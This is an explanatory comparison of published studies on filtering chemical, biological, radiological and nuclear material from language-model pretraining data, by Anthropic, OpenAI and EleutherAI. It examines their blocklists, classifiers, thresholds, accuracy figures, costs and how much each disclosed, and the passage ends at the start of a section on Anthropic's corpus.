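# What published studies of hazardous pretraining-data filtering reveal about their pipelines

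## What a pretraining filter is and which studies are compared

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, it learns to predict text from a corpus of hundreds of billions or even trillions of tokens, much of it copied from the web. Post-training then teaches the model to answer questions, work through problems and refuse certain requests. Most of the facts a model can recall come from pretraining documents that no one picked individually.

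A small share of the documents in a pretraining corpus relates to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A pretraining filter removes these documents before the model trains on the corpus. Deciding which documents to remove is difficult because much of the relevant science is dual-use. The same paper on viruses can help a vaccine laboratory and, in principle, someone who wants to cause harm.

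Three groups publicly described filters of this kind in August 2025. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, briefly discusses the data filtering for two models that the company released for anyone to download. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter built and tested at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, together with the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The groups disclosed very different amounts about what they did.

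### The path of one document

Suppose a veterinary school posted a lecture handout online explaining how a disease moves through a poultry flock and how a vet confirms the diagnosis, and a crawler copied it into a pretraining corpus. The developer has a filtering pipeline, a sequence of steps that determines whether each document stays in the corpus. EleutherAI's corpus held over 400 million documents, too many for people to read, so software makes nearly all of these decisions.

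The pipeline that O'Brien and colleagues built starts with a blocklist of specialist terms. A program checks each document against the list and sends any with at least two matches on for closer review. The handout uses the vocabulary of virology, so it has several matches. A recipe or a football report has none and goes straight through to training, as about nine in ten documents do. This first step is crude, but it takes almost no compute and spares the developer from running a more compute-intensive tool on the whole corpus.

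That more compute-intensive tool is a classifier, a smaller model that reads the text and scores how likely it is to be hazardous. Developers train it on examples labelled by experts or other models. A word lookup cannot distinguish a handout on diagnosing a disease from a text on misusing one if both use the same terms. A classifier may be able to, because it takes the surrounding sentences into account. The handout might score 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

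The pipeline removes a document when its score *s* is above a threshold *t*, which the developer chooses. At a threshold of 0.5, the handout stays in the training data, but at 0.2 the pipeline removes all of it, including the paragraphs on washing boots. Lowering the threshold reduces the amount of hazardous text the filter misses (false negatives) but increases the amount of harmless text it removes (false positives), and no threshold avoids both errors unless the classifier is perfect.

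Filtering removes training data, so researchers have to make up the difference for a fair comparison with an unfiltered model. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered corpus from a larger initial pool so that it had as many examples as the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues trained for slightly more than one pass over the filtered data to reach the same token count as their unfiltered model. With one of their two filters, they also put back documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, as replacements in the annealing phase, a short final part of pretraining on a richer mix of data. If the classifier cleared the handout, it might well be one of those replacements.

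Not every pipeline has all these steps. The stricter of the two main filters in *Deep Ignorance* has no classifier and removes any document with two blocked terms, so it would remove the handout without assessing it as a whole. Anthropic's team scored every document in the corpus with a classifier, without first using a word lookup to narrow the set. The same harmless handout can therefore pass one developer's filter and be removed by another's, so knowing that a developer "filtered" its data is not enough to tell whether the handout was removed.

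Developers also use a blunter method, downsampling, which reduces a data source by a fixed factor without judging each document for hazard. If a developer halves a collection of biology texts, each text has an even chance of being kept, whatever it contains. OpenAI used both filtering and downsampling on the data for its gpt-oss models.

### Why developers filter before training

Knowledge that a model has already absorbed is hard to remove. Unlearning techniques adjust a finished model so that it can no longer produce a given body of knowledge, but according to Chen and colleagues, existing methods struggle to remove harmful content completely without damaging other abilities. Refusal training, the more common safeguard, teaches a model to decline to give information it still holds, and users regularly find prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusal. In a blog post on its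 *Deep Ignorance* study, EleutherAI argues for filtering on the grounds that a model that does not know something is of little help with it, even if it never refuses.

The argument is strongest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A company that serves a model through its own website can monitor what users ask and block dangerous exchanges, but it loses that option once it publishes the weights. OpenAI notes in the gpt-oss model card that it cannot add safeguards to a released model or revoke access to it. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a small set of chosen examples. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier studies in which several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer undid the protections that developers had added after pretraining.

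The *Deep Ignorance* team has made stronger and weaker claims about how well filtering works. Stephen Casper of the AI Security Institute, a co-author, said in a University of Oxford press release that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training attempts. In its own post, EleutherAI more cautiously claims resistance to tampering and does not expect a filter to hold against unlimited fine-tuning on high-quality data. EleutherAI's account is the better guide, because an attacker who has the right texts can still train the model on them later.

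The year before the three efforts appeared, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) listed pretraining filters among the available defences in *The WMDP Benchmark*, but objected that users could put the knowledge back by fine-tuning. They argued for unlearning instead, at least for models that a company keeps on its own servers. Filters also do nothing about information that reaches the model after training, for instance through a web search. If the filter's threshold turns out to be wrong, correcting the mistake is expensive because it requires pretraining a new model.

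### Proxy knowledge and the WMDP benchmark

To find out whether a filter worked, researchers need to test what the model knows. Publishing a set of weapons questions and answers would spread the knowledge the filter is meant to withhold, so researchers usually test proxy knowledge, which is close to a hazardous topic but judged safe to study openly. A model that fails the proxy questions probably lacks the hazardous knowledge too.

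The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) applies this idea to biology, chemistry and computer security. It is a public set of multiple-choice questions with four options each, so random guessing scores 25%. The benchmark has 4,157 questions in an early version of the paper and 3,668 in later ones; the biology part, WMDP-Bio, has roughly 1,200. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard: general science, which a model should keep; a middle level, which the questions cover; and directly dangerous information, which the benchmark leaves out. Each question concerns a precursor of dangerous knowledge (something one would have to learn first), something closely related to it, or a single component of it. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled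 material before release. Li and colleagues also released collections of related text, which other researchers have since used to build filters.

WMDP has limits that affect the claims of all three groups. Li and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge for misuse, but they don't treat a high score as proof of danger, because a model may know the facts and still be unable to combine them. The benchmark also has no radiological or nuclear questions, so a developer who filters for all four kinds of CBRN weapon can use it to test only for chemical and biological knowledge.

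EleutherAI says it could be relatively open about the data and results of *Deep Ignorance* because the study filtered for proxy knowledge rather than actual weapons information. A company that filters for the actual information has more reason to disclose less.

### Who published what

Anthropic described its experiment in a post on its Alignment Science blog on 19 August 2025, with eleven named authors. The researchers tested whether removing CBRN information from pretraining data would lower a model's score on harmful knowledge without reducing its useful abilities. They tied the work to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published commitments on dangerous capabilities. They compared several classifiers, picked one, and pretrained paired models, which were trained alike except that one saw filtered data and the other unfiltered data. The post does not name any Claude product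 trained this way.

OpenAI described its filter in two documents, both published in August 2025. The model card, dated 5 August, accompanied the release of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b and has one sentence on the filter, in its passage on training data. OpenAI writes there that it filtered for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, "by reusing the CBRN pre-training filters from GPT-4o", an earlier OpenAI model. The companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), examines how dangerous gpt-oss could become if a capable attacker fine-tuned it for harm, and its findings contributed to the decision to release the model. It mentions the filter only in passing, while explaining how OpenAI trained the model, and adds that OpenAI downsampled several biology-related datasets by a factor of about two. It also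 compares gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without that downsampling.

*Deep Ignorance* is a conventional research paper with ten authors. It appeared as a preprint in August 2025, was revised in February 2026, and was published that year at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). It asks whether filtering the pretraining data can make an open-weight model harder to tamper with. It covers a narrower subject than Anthropic's study, biological proxy knowledge only, and compares 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. The models were built for research, and the paper doesn't claim that they compete with current models of similar size. Training stopped once the unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP-Bio, and the rest of the computing budget went to the filtering experiments.

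It would be unreasonable to expect the same disclosure from all three. Anthropic's post and *Deep Ignorance* report experiments on filtering, so readers can fairly ask how the researchers did them. The gpt-oss model card describes a product and only mentions filtering. One sentence on the subject in a model card is not evidence that OpenAI set out to hide anything.

The gpt-oss models, though, are the only ones of the three that a company released as a product, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. The filter with the most direct bearing on the public therefore has the briefest description. EleutherAI complained in its post that developers say they filter for safety but none describes the method, the amount of text removed or the measured effect, and it cited the gpt-oss card as an example. Anthropic's post, which cites *Deep Ignorance* as concurrent work, answers part of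 that complaint by describing a method and an effect. The rest of the complaint still applies to models already in use.

### Degrees of disclosure and ways of checking

A developer can state a step of its pipeline, quantify it, or release the blocklist, classifier or trained model itself. OpenAI states a step when it writes that it reused the filters from GPT-4o. Wallace and colleagues quantify one with their factor of about two. EleutherAI released 18 models, including a baseline trained on unfiltered data, along with many intermediate versions saved during training. The level of disclosure can vary within a study, since a group may release its models, give a number for its threshold and only mention where its training examples came from. It also doesn't measure quality, because a filter that nobody outside the company has seen may work very well.

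Disclosure matters because it lets outsiders check claims about a filter. They can do this in four ways, each needing more material than the one before.

1. **Redo the arithmetic.** Chen and colleagues print the accuracy of both paired models and the score that guessing would earn, so anyone can recompute the percentage reduction they report. This confirms that the published numbers agree with one another. It cannot confirm that the measurements behind them were sound.
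2. **Test a released model.** An outsider can download gpt-oss and ask it biology questions. The answers show what the model knows, but they cannot isolate what the filter did, because OpenAI has published no unfiltered twin to set beside it. With paired models the tester can attribute a difference in scores to the data.
3. **Rerun a released filter.** Someone who has the blocklist, the classifier and the threshold can run them on documents of their own choosing, see what goes and what stays, and count the errors. If any one of these parts is missing, the outsider is testing a different filter. The computing cost is moderate. O'Brien and colleagues' full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end Nvidia processors, or some 2,900 processor-hours.
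4. **Retrain from scratch.** An outsider repeats the whole experiment, with and without the filter, and compares the results. No other check tests the causal claim so directly, and few can afford it. According to the model card, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on processors of the same type, more than 700 times as much as the filtering run.

The four do not include review by invitation. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined the fine-tuning tests that OpenAI had run on gpt-oss, working partly from an early draft that OpenAI shared with it and other outside reviewers. Such a review can go deeper than a member of the public could, but other readers cannot repeat it and have to trust the reviewer. METR also examined only the fine-tuning tests, not the pretraining filter.

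The degrees of disclosure do not always match the ways of checking, and thresholds are the awkward case. Chen and colleagues report their main result at a threshold of 0.939, so that step counts as quantified under the scheme above. A cut-off so close to 1 can give the impression of a cautious filter that removes only the most blatant material.

A filter's threshold, such as Anthropic's 0.939, doesn't show how much the filter removes unless the reader also has the classifier that produced the scores. If a second classifier raised every score from Anthropic's to the tenth power, it would rank all documents in the same order, and a threshold of 0.53 would remove exactly the documents that 0.939 removed before, even though the lower number suggests a filter that removes far more. Two classifiers can also share the threshold of 0.939 while one scores one document in ten thousand above it and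 the other scores one in five above it. Someone with the classifier could estimate how much the filter removes by running it on a sample of web pages. For readers without the classifier, the fraction of the corpus that the filter removed would be far more informative than the threshold.

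## What was disclosed about the classifiers

An outsider judging a filter first needs to know how well its classifier separates hazardous documents from harmless ones. Anthropic and *Deep Ignorance* both report figures on this, but OpenAI gives none in its account of gpt-oss.

### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of flagged documents that really are hazardous. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the classifier flags. A classifier that flags everything has perfect recall and very poor precision, while one that flags a single blatant document has perfect precision and almost no recall. Researchers often combine the two in one number, the F1 score:

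F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a classifier's F1 is high only when both are high.

O'Brien and colleagues tested their blocklist on labelled documents from the WMDP text collections and reported a precision of 58.28%, a recall of 98.02% and an F1 of 73.10, which is consistent with the other two figures. The blocklist caught about 98 of every 100 documents with proxy knowledge, and about 42 of every 100 documents it flagged were harmless.

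F1 treats missing a hazardous document and wrongly flagging a harmless one as equally bad, but developers rarely see them that way. The *Deep Ignorance* team chose to remove too much rather than too little, so a classifier with high recall and mediocre precision suited them. A classifier with precision and recall swapped would have the same F1 of 73.10 but would leave more than 40% of the hazardous documents in the training data.

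An F1 score also depends on how common hazardous documents are in the test set. For example, a classifier that flags 94% of hazardous documents and 6% of harmless ones would have precision, recall and F1 of 0.94 on a test set with equal numbers of each. On a million web pages of which 1,000 are hazardous, it would flag 940 hazardous pages and 59,940 harmless ones, so its precision would drop to 0.015 and its F1 to about 0.03. A published F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the test documents.

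### The classifiers that Anthropic tried

Chen and colleagues tried five kinds of classifier, two of them in more than one version.

| Method | How it scores a document | Model behind it | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned constitutional classifier | A model trained on labelled examples judges the text | A "small model", much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.94 |
| Prompted constitutional classifier (two versions) | A general model checks the text against written rules | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 for the best |
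| Holdout loss (two versions) | Two models predict the text, and the scorer compares how well they do | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Lower, given in a chart |
| FastText | Learned weights for words and word pairs | No large model | Lower, given in a chart |
| Named-entity matching | Density of listed names in the text | None | Not measured |

A constitution here is a set of rules in ordinary language that defines which content counts as harmful. A developer can put the rules in the prompt of a capable general model and use the model to flag violations. This requires no extra training, but the large model must process every document. Fine-tuning a small model on labelled examples takes more work at the start, but each later judgement then takes much less compute.

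Holdout loss works because a model predicts text better when it has trained on similar text. Anthropic's team built a "canary" model, specialised in harmful CBRN content, and compared it with an ordinary base model. If the canary predicts a document much better than the base model does, the document probably resembles the harmful material. The team made one canary by fine-tuning a base model on harmful documents, and another by putting harmful documents in the prompt of a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse requests.

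The two remaining methods are much simpler. FastText looks only at single words and neighbouring pairs, so it largely ignores word order. Named-entity matching is the method most similar to the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist, but Anthropic's version measures the density of matches, while the blocklist counts them. This matters for long documents, because a rule that flags any document with two matches would flag a 600-page textbook containing two listed names, even though its match density would be close to zero.

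Chen and colleagues rank the methods by cost without giving figures. Name matching was the cheapest, FastText was orders of magnitude cheaper than the fine-tuned small model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole pretraining corpus. They therefore used the small model for the full scan, despite its slightly lower F1.

### The documents behind 0.96 and 0.94

Anthropic had no labelled documents to test its classifiers on, so it generated some. For harmless examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For harmful examples, the helpful-only version of the same model answered questions from WMDP.

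The F1 scores therefore measure how well a classifier can tell Claude's answers to WMDP questions from Claude's answers to ordinary science questions. This is much easier than sorting a web corpus, which contains research papers, forum threads, news reports and long documents with one worrying paragraph. The prompted classifier's task may have been easier still, because the same model wrote the test documents and judged them.

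Neither score covers radiological or nuclear material, which WMDP leaves out. Chen and colleagues also don't state how many documents they generated or in what proportions. Without the number, a reader cannot tell whether the gap between 0.96 and 0.94 is larger than chance would produce.

The team also reviewed samples of flagged text from real documents by hand and found that it matched the CBRN information they wanted to remove. This is reassuring evidence about precision, which can fall badly on a real corpus. But the post doesn't give the number of documents they reviewed, and reading flagged documents cannot reveal the hazardous ones that a classifier missed.

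### Why the best classifier made the worst filter

Training models on the filtered data is a better test of a filter. Chen and colleagues did this for three filters: the fine-tuned classifier alone, the fine-tuned classifier with name matching in parallel, and a two-step filter combining the fine-tuned and prompted classifiers. They compared the models' scores on CBRN questions and on ordinary chemistry and biology.

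Name matching brought no consistent improvement, perhaps because the fine-tuned classifier already caught most documents with the listed names. The two-step filter did worst, even though it included the classifier with the highest F1. The model trained on the filter's output scored slightly higher on CBRN questions than a model trained on unfiltered data.

Chen and colleagues call this result somewhat surprising and offer two explanations. Real pretraining documents may differ from the synthetic ones used to compute the F1 scores, so a classifier that did well on synthetic documents could fail on real ones. They also suspect that harm is hard to define in a prompt, but that a fine-tuned model can learn to recognise it from labelled examples.

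The prompted classifier's position in the pipeline probably also matters. In a two-step filter, the second classifier normally reviews only what the first one flagged, and a document is removed from the corpus only if both flag it. The second step can improve precision but not recall, because it cannot add documents that the first step missed. Its cases are also harder. In the F1 test, the prompted classifier had to distinguish answers about weapons from answers to ordinary science questions. As a second step, it had to sort documents that another classifier had already flagged, and any hazardous document it cleared by mistake went back into the training data.

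Missed documents would explain why the two-step filter failed to lower the CBRN score, but not why the score rose, since a filter that removed nothing relevant should leave it about the same. The rise may be due to chance. Chen and colleagues give a margin of ±0.4 percentage points for their main result, and the unfiltered model beat random guessing by only 8.7 points, so a change of about 5% in the relative score is within the noise.

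The classifiers' ranking by F1 did not match their ranking by effect in the pretraining experiment. Anthropic's choice of the fine-tuned classifier rests on that experiment, which is much stronger evidence than the F1 score of 0.94. Most developers will not pretrain several models to compare filters, and a high F1 on synthetic documents is weak evidence for choosing one.

### What Anthropic left out

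The post doesn't contain enough information to rebuild the chosen classifier, because Chen and colleagues don't print the CBRN constitution. They refer readers to a 2025 paper on constitutional classifiers by Sharma and colleagues, which has an example constitution in an appendix. The example shows the format, but the boundary between dangerous and acceptable chemistry depends on the wording of the CBRN constitution, and the experience of Chen's team with prompts suggests that this wording is difficult to get right.

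The origin of the training labels is also unclear. According to the post, the team fine-tuned the small model on labelled harmful and harmless data, yet had no labelled data for the evaluation. The most likely explanation is that the training examples were synthetic too. If so, the classifier may have been trained on text much like its test data, and the 0.94 would overstate its performance. Chen and colleagues neither confirm nor rule this out, and they don't give the number of training examples.

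The small model's size is also described only as "much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku", and Anthropic has not published the size of Haiku. Outsiders therefore cannot estimate how much computing power the full scan took, or whether a smaller developer could afford the same method.

### How the *Deep Ignorance* team built its blocklist

O'Brien and colleagues disclose much more of their method. They started with 15,231 scientific papers from the WMDP "forget" collection, which Li and colleagues had compiled for experiments on unlearning. They used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to extract scientific keywords that seldom appear in general text from each paper. They prompted it to skip common English words, broad scientific vocabulary and terms that the COVID-19 pandemic had made familiar. In a second round, the same model classified each keyword, in isolation, as relevant or not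 relevant to biological risk.

A frequency test then removed terms that were too common in ordinary biology, leaving 6,178. The paper includes a random sample of 100, and many are everyday terms in molecular biology and immunology. Two such terms in one document are weak evidence of anything dangerous, which helps explain the low precision.

O'Brien and colleagues describe their frequency test in two ways that would produce different blocklists. They define the ratio as the percentage of proxy papers that contain a term, divided by the number of general biology papers that contain it, and they set the minimum at 0.4 after trying several values on validation data. They then write that proxy documents therefore make up at least 40% of each term's occurrences. A term found in 40 proxy papers and 100 general ones scores 0.4 as a ratio of proxy to general papers, so it stays on the list. But its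 proxy share is 40 out of 140, or 29%, so the 40% rule would remove it. The team links to its filtering code, which should show which rule they applied.

The prompts are also published with redactions, which cover the worked examples for keyword extraction and the criteria for judging whether a keyword is relevant to biological risk. A keyword list rebuilt from these prompts would resemble the original but not be identical to it.

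### How accurate the blocklist was on web text

The 98.02% recall comes from a test on scientific papers and on versions of those papers that another Llama model had rewritten as lectures, articles and exams. O'Brien and colleagues created the rewritten versions because a list drawn from journal articles might miss hazardous knowledge in other forms. They kept all versions of a paper in the same data split, so the test set contained no rewritten copies of training documents. However, every hazardous example in the test still derives from a scientific paper.

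A second test added web documents, and precision fell to 44.02% while recall rose slightly to 98.21%, for an F1 of 60.80. The test adds no new information about the blocklist, because the added documents came from a sample of web pages that the blocklist had already flagged and was bound to flag again. The test data included 7,664 such pages, of which Llama 3.3 70B had labelled 1,027 as proxy knowledge and 6,637 as harmless. Counting every page as flagged and adding the pages to the first test gives the same precision and recall as the published figures.

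In the same sample, across the training, validation and test data, Llama labelled 74,865 web pages that the blocklist had flagged and classed 8,538 of them (11%) as containing proxy knowledge. If the sample is representative and the labels are right, almost nine in ten of the web pages that the blocklist catches are harmless. The harmless share could be even higher, because the prompt told Llama to count borderline documents as proxy knowledge and to lean towards doing the same for technical text about COVID.

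O'Brien and colleagues don't calculate this figure. They say they did not measure their filters' accuracy on the actual training corpora because labelling so much data would be a large task, and they accept that false positives are probably common. They read a random sample of the removed documents, and their impressions fit the 11%. The removed web pages included non-technical reports on the pandemic, such as a news story about oil prices. Most of the removed pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were probably harmless. One wrongly removed document was about monitoring droughts.

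Low precision matters more for the stricter filter, which has no classifier to clear harmless documents.

### The ModernBERT classifier

The classifier in the *Deep Ignorance* pipeline is a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to sorting and scoring text rather than writing it. The team first tried two older models of the same type, BERT and SciBERT, but ModernBERT did better, probably because it can read up to 8,192 tokens at once. The pipeline splits longer documents into chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. Long documents are therefore more likely to be flagged, and one passage can remove an entire textbook from the training data.

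ModernBERT learned from 198,184 documents.

| Origin of the training documents | Proxy knowledge | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Original documents from the WMDP collections | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Versions rewritten by a Llama model | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web pages labelled by Llama 3.3 70B | 6,485 | 53,051 |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 |

O'Brien and colleagues describe the biology examples as expert-labelled, which is true of the original documents in the first row. These make up 37% of the total. The rest is text that a model wrote or labelled, which the team added so that the classifier would recognise hazardous knowledge outside journal articles. The harmless originals include texts on computer security, economics, physics, chemistry and law, so that the classifier would not flag every technical document.

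Further upstream, Li and colleagues used keywords to keep risky topics out of the general biology collection, but they released neither the keywords nor a record of which paper each WMDP question came from. Even the most open of the three efforts inherited labels whose origin its authors could not fully trace. Only researchers who register can access the forget collection.

The forget collection also includes the papers on which Li and colleagues based the WMDP-Bio questions. The *Deep Ignorance* filter was therefore trained on the same literature used to write the benchmark that tested it. This is reasonable for an experiment on whether filtering can work at all. A developer who wanted to remove actual weapons knowledge would have no benchmark with matching source papers and should expect the filter to match its target less precisely.

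O'Brien and colleagues' table of classification scores covers only the blocklist. They report no precision, recall or F1 for ModernBERT, although they had 30,330 labelled test documents. Anthropic reports an F1 score for its classifier but does not disclose the classifier's training data or size. Readers therefore cannot compare the two classifiers on any common measure.

### What the filter cost

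*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al.) documents its filter's computing requirements better than any other part of the filter. Training one model took about 3.14 × 10²² floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a processor. The most compute-intensive filter, which applied both the blocklist and ModernBERT to all the data, added 2.62 × 10²⁰, or 0.83%. The version that used ModernBERT only in the annealing phase added 0.61%. Neither figure includes the blocklist lookups, which run on ordinary processors and take very little computing power by comparison.

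About half of the 0.83% of training compute went to generating the rewritten papers, and another sixth to labeling with Llama. Running ModernBERT over every flagged document took less than a third, or about 0.25% of the training compute. The preparation is done only once, so a developer who reused the classifier on another corpus would need compute only to run it.

The percentage should also fall for larger models. Training a larger model takes more operations, while the number ModernBERT needs to read a document stays the same. O'Brien and colleagues mention this only as a possibility, but it follows from their formula as long as the corpus doesn't change. The compute required is therefore a poor reason not to filter, at least with a method like this one. Anthropic's approach may use more compute, since its classifier read every document, but Chen and colleagues published no total.

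### Which parts an outsider can download

In March 2026, the Hugging Face collection for *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues) listed the trained models, the test sets and both original training corpora in unfiltered form. It did not list the 6,178-term blocklist or the fine-tuned ModernBERT classifier. The classifier is also missing from the paper's table of released models.

The filtering code is on GitHub, and EleutherAI links to it from the page of its unfiltered model. The Hugging Face collection alone is not enough to rerun the filter. A researcher can download the 410 million input documents, but needs the blocklist and the classifier to find out which ones the team removed. Without them, the researcher would have to rebuild both from the description, which would be difficult because the prompts are redacted and the ratio is ambiguous.

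### OpenAI's reference to GPT-4o

OpenAI's gpt-oss model card mentions the reuse of GPT-4o's CBRN filters in one phrase, which cites the GPT-4o system card, a report on that model's safety and testing. The phrase gives no classifier type, training set, accuracy score or cost.

The wording indicates that OpenAI had CBRN filters before gpt-oss and considered them good enough to reuse. The plural "filters" might mean one classifier for each kind of weapon, several steps in sequence, or just loose usage. It is also unclear whether OpenAI kept the classifier's old threshold or adjusted it. This could make a considerable difference because gpt-oss was trained on data focused on science, mathematics and code. At the same threshold, the filter would probably flag a larger share of such data than of general web text, and more of what it flagged could be legitimate science.

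OpenAI used the same filters for GPT-4o and gpt-oss, but the open-weight gpt-oss relied on them more because GPT-4o is proprietary and has other safeguards. OpenAI also downsampled biology data for gpt-oss, but the card's passage on pretraining data doesn't mention any test of whether the old filters were strict enough for an open-weight model.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published two days after the gpt-oss release, describes the company's data processing in more general terms. The pipeline includes "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks". OpenAI uses its Moderation API, a service that flags text in categories such as violence and hate, together with "safety classifiers" to keep out harmful or sensitive content. Its only example of such content is sexual material involving minors. The passage on training data doesn't mention CBRN.

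In the gpt-oss card, OpenAI gives the filter's subject and origin but doesn't say which tools it used. The GPT-5 card names tools without specifying the subject. Its "safety classifiers" may plausibly include the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, since GPT-5's fast model is GPT-4o's successor, but the passage doesn't confirm this. The passage opens with "Like OpenAI's other models", which suggests standard language that the company adapts from card to card.

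The omission is notable because OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, as a precaution and without definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Readers can't learn from the card's description of the data whether OpenAI had removed the relevant texts from training, which would help them understand why a model has such capability.

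In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, calls the large companies "incredibly secretive" about filtering and points to OpenAI's hints about filtering in both gpt-oss and GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues published their more detailed account five days later.

A later Anthropic post is also brief about filtering, though more critical of it. The post presents an alternative that confines dual-use knowledge to a removable part of a model's weights. In it, Anthropic says it previously "filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear weapons" out of pretraining data. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because the result is a single model with one fixed set of capabilities. Even a classifier that made no mistakes would withhold the same knowledge from a vaccine researcher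 and from someone with bad intentions, whereas a removable part could be left in place for the researcher.

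## What was disclosed about the data sources

Of the three groups, only the *Deep Ignorance* team named its sources for both the corpus it filtered and the labelled examples used to train the filter. The corpus determines how much hazardous text there is to remove, and a filter trained only on journal articles may miss the same knowledge in a forum thread.

### The corpora in *Deep Ignorance*

For the main part of pretraining, O'Brien and colleagues used about 500 billion tokens from DCLM, a public corpus of English-language web pages, in a version from which the AI company Zyphra had removed duplicates. These tokens came from 409,935,485 documents, an average of about 1,220 tokens each.

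The corpus the team calls unfiltered had not been filtered for biology, but the makers of DCLM had already used models to select pages for quality and diversity. A developer who starts from a raw web crawl would have more junk to sort through, and a biology filter might make different mistakes on that crawl.

The annealing phase added another 50 billion tokens. Half came from DCLM pages that the model had not yet been trained on, and the rest came from more specialised collections. The last column of the table gives the average number of tokens per document.

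| Component | Content | Tokens (billions) | Documents | Tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | Web pages | 25.00 | 20,491,488 | 1,220 |
| peS2o | Academic papers from Semantic Scholar | 11.45 | 31,128,154 | 368 |
| Flan | Instructions with model answers | 8.43 | 28,632,434 | 294 |
| Wikipedia | Encyclopedia articles | 3.68 | 6,171,220 | 596 |
| StackExchange | Questions and answers | 1.41 | 2,478,341 | 569 |
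| Camel | Questions and answers in biology, chemistry and physics | 0.03 | 60,000 | About 500 |

The team modelled this mixture on the one for OLMo 2, an open model whose developers emphasised mathematics, but increased the share of science. They wanted to raise the unfiltered model's score on WMDP-Bio, because a filter cannot show much effect if that score is already low. As a result, the mixture probably contains more of the material the filter targets than an ordinary developer's data would, so the results may not carry over directly to a corpus with less biology.

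The academic documents average only 368 tokens, so most are probably abstracts. Both of the removed Semantic Scholar documents that the team prints are abstracts. If most are, the largest scientific source in the mixture consists mainly of summaries of findings, with little of the detail on methods found in full papers.

O'Brien and colleagues also report a total of 89,061,637 documents, which is 100,000 more than the sum of the components. The token counts do add up, so this is probably a slip. The team released the mixture, so anyone can check this by counting the documents, which isn't possible for the other corpora discussed here.

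### The labelled text behind the filter

The labelled text came mainly from the WMDP collections of Li and colleagues, who took the papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. The "forget" collection has 24,453 papers with proxy knowledge, and the "retain" collection has 66,360 on general biology. Researchers have to register for the forget collection, so access to it is tighter than to the public corpora, whose hundreds of millions of documents may include similar papers.

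O'Brien and colleagues write in the main text that they extracted blocklist keywords from all 24,453 forget papers, but in the appendix that they used only the 15,231 set aside for training. They measured the blocklist's 98% recall on other papers in the same collection, and this test would overstate recall if those papers had also supplied keywords. The appendix is more detailed and probably right, but its table of training, validation and test documents accounts for only 20,119 of the forget papers, leaving 4,334 in none of the three groups.

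Labelled text of this quality is expensive. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues say that Li and colleagues reported a cost of over $200,000 for making the WMDP datasets and benchmark. O'Brien and colleagues could build on WMDP without paying for it, and their own pretraining runs fell under a computing contract worth $476,000. A developer who wanted to filter text on nuclear weapons, which WMDP leaves out, would have to pay experts to assemble a collection or generate one with a model.

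### The documents that the team withheld

Both training mixtures used in *Deep Ignorance* are public in their unfiltered form. But *Deep Ignorance* states that, out of caution, "we avoid releasing our dataset of filtered pretraining data". Here "filtered" could mean either the documents that the filter removed or the corpus that remained, though the reference to caution suggests the removed documents.

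The team has to withhold the cleaned corpus as well as the removed documents, because anyone with the cleaned corpus could compare it with the public unfiltered one and identify what was removed.

The removed text is already public, because every removed document is also in the unfiltered mixtures. The team has withheld which documents the filter removed. This makes a ready-sorted collection of proxy knowledge harder to get, but it also makes the filter harder to check. An outsider cannot look up whether the filter removed a particular page, or randomly sample the removed pages and count the harmless ones.

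O'Brien and colleagues print twelve removed documents, two chosen at random from each of the six sources in the annealing mixture. Both the blocklist and the classifier had flagged all of them. Four have nothing to do with biology. They are the oil-price story, the text on drought monitoring, a Wikipedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. Twelve documents are too few to estimate an error rate, but they are the only part of the withheld set that readers can examine directly.

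The team also charts the removed annealing documents by source. Most came from Semantic Scholar and DCLM. For those two sources, the filter with a classifier and the blocklist alone flagged largely the same documents, but they differed on most of the flagged StackExchange posts. The team suggests that false positives in Flan may come from its many translation exercises, since the classifier was trained only on English text.

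### Anthropic's unnamed corpus

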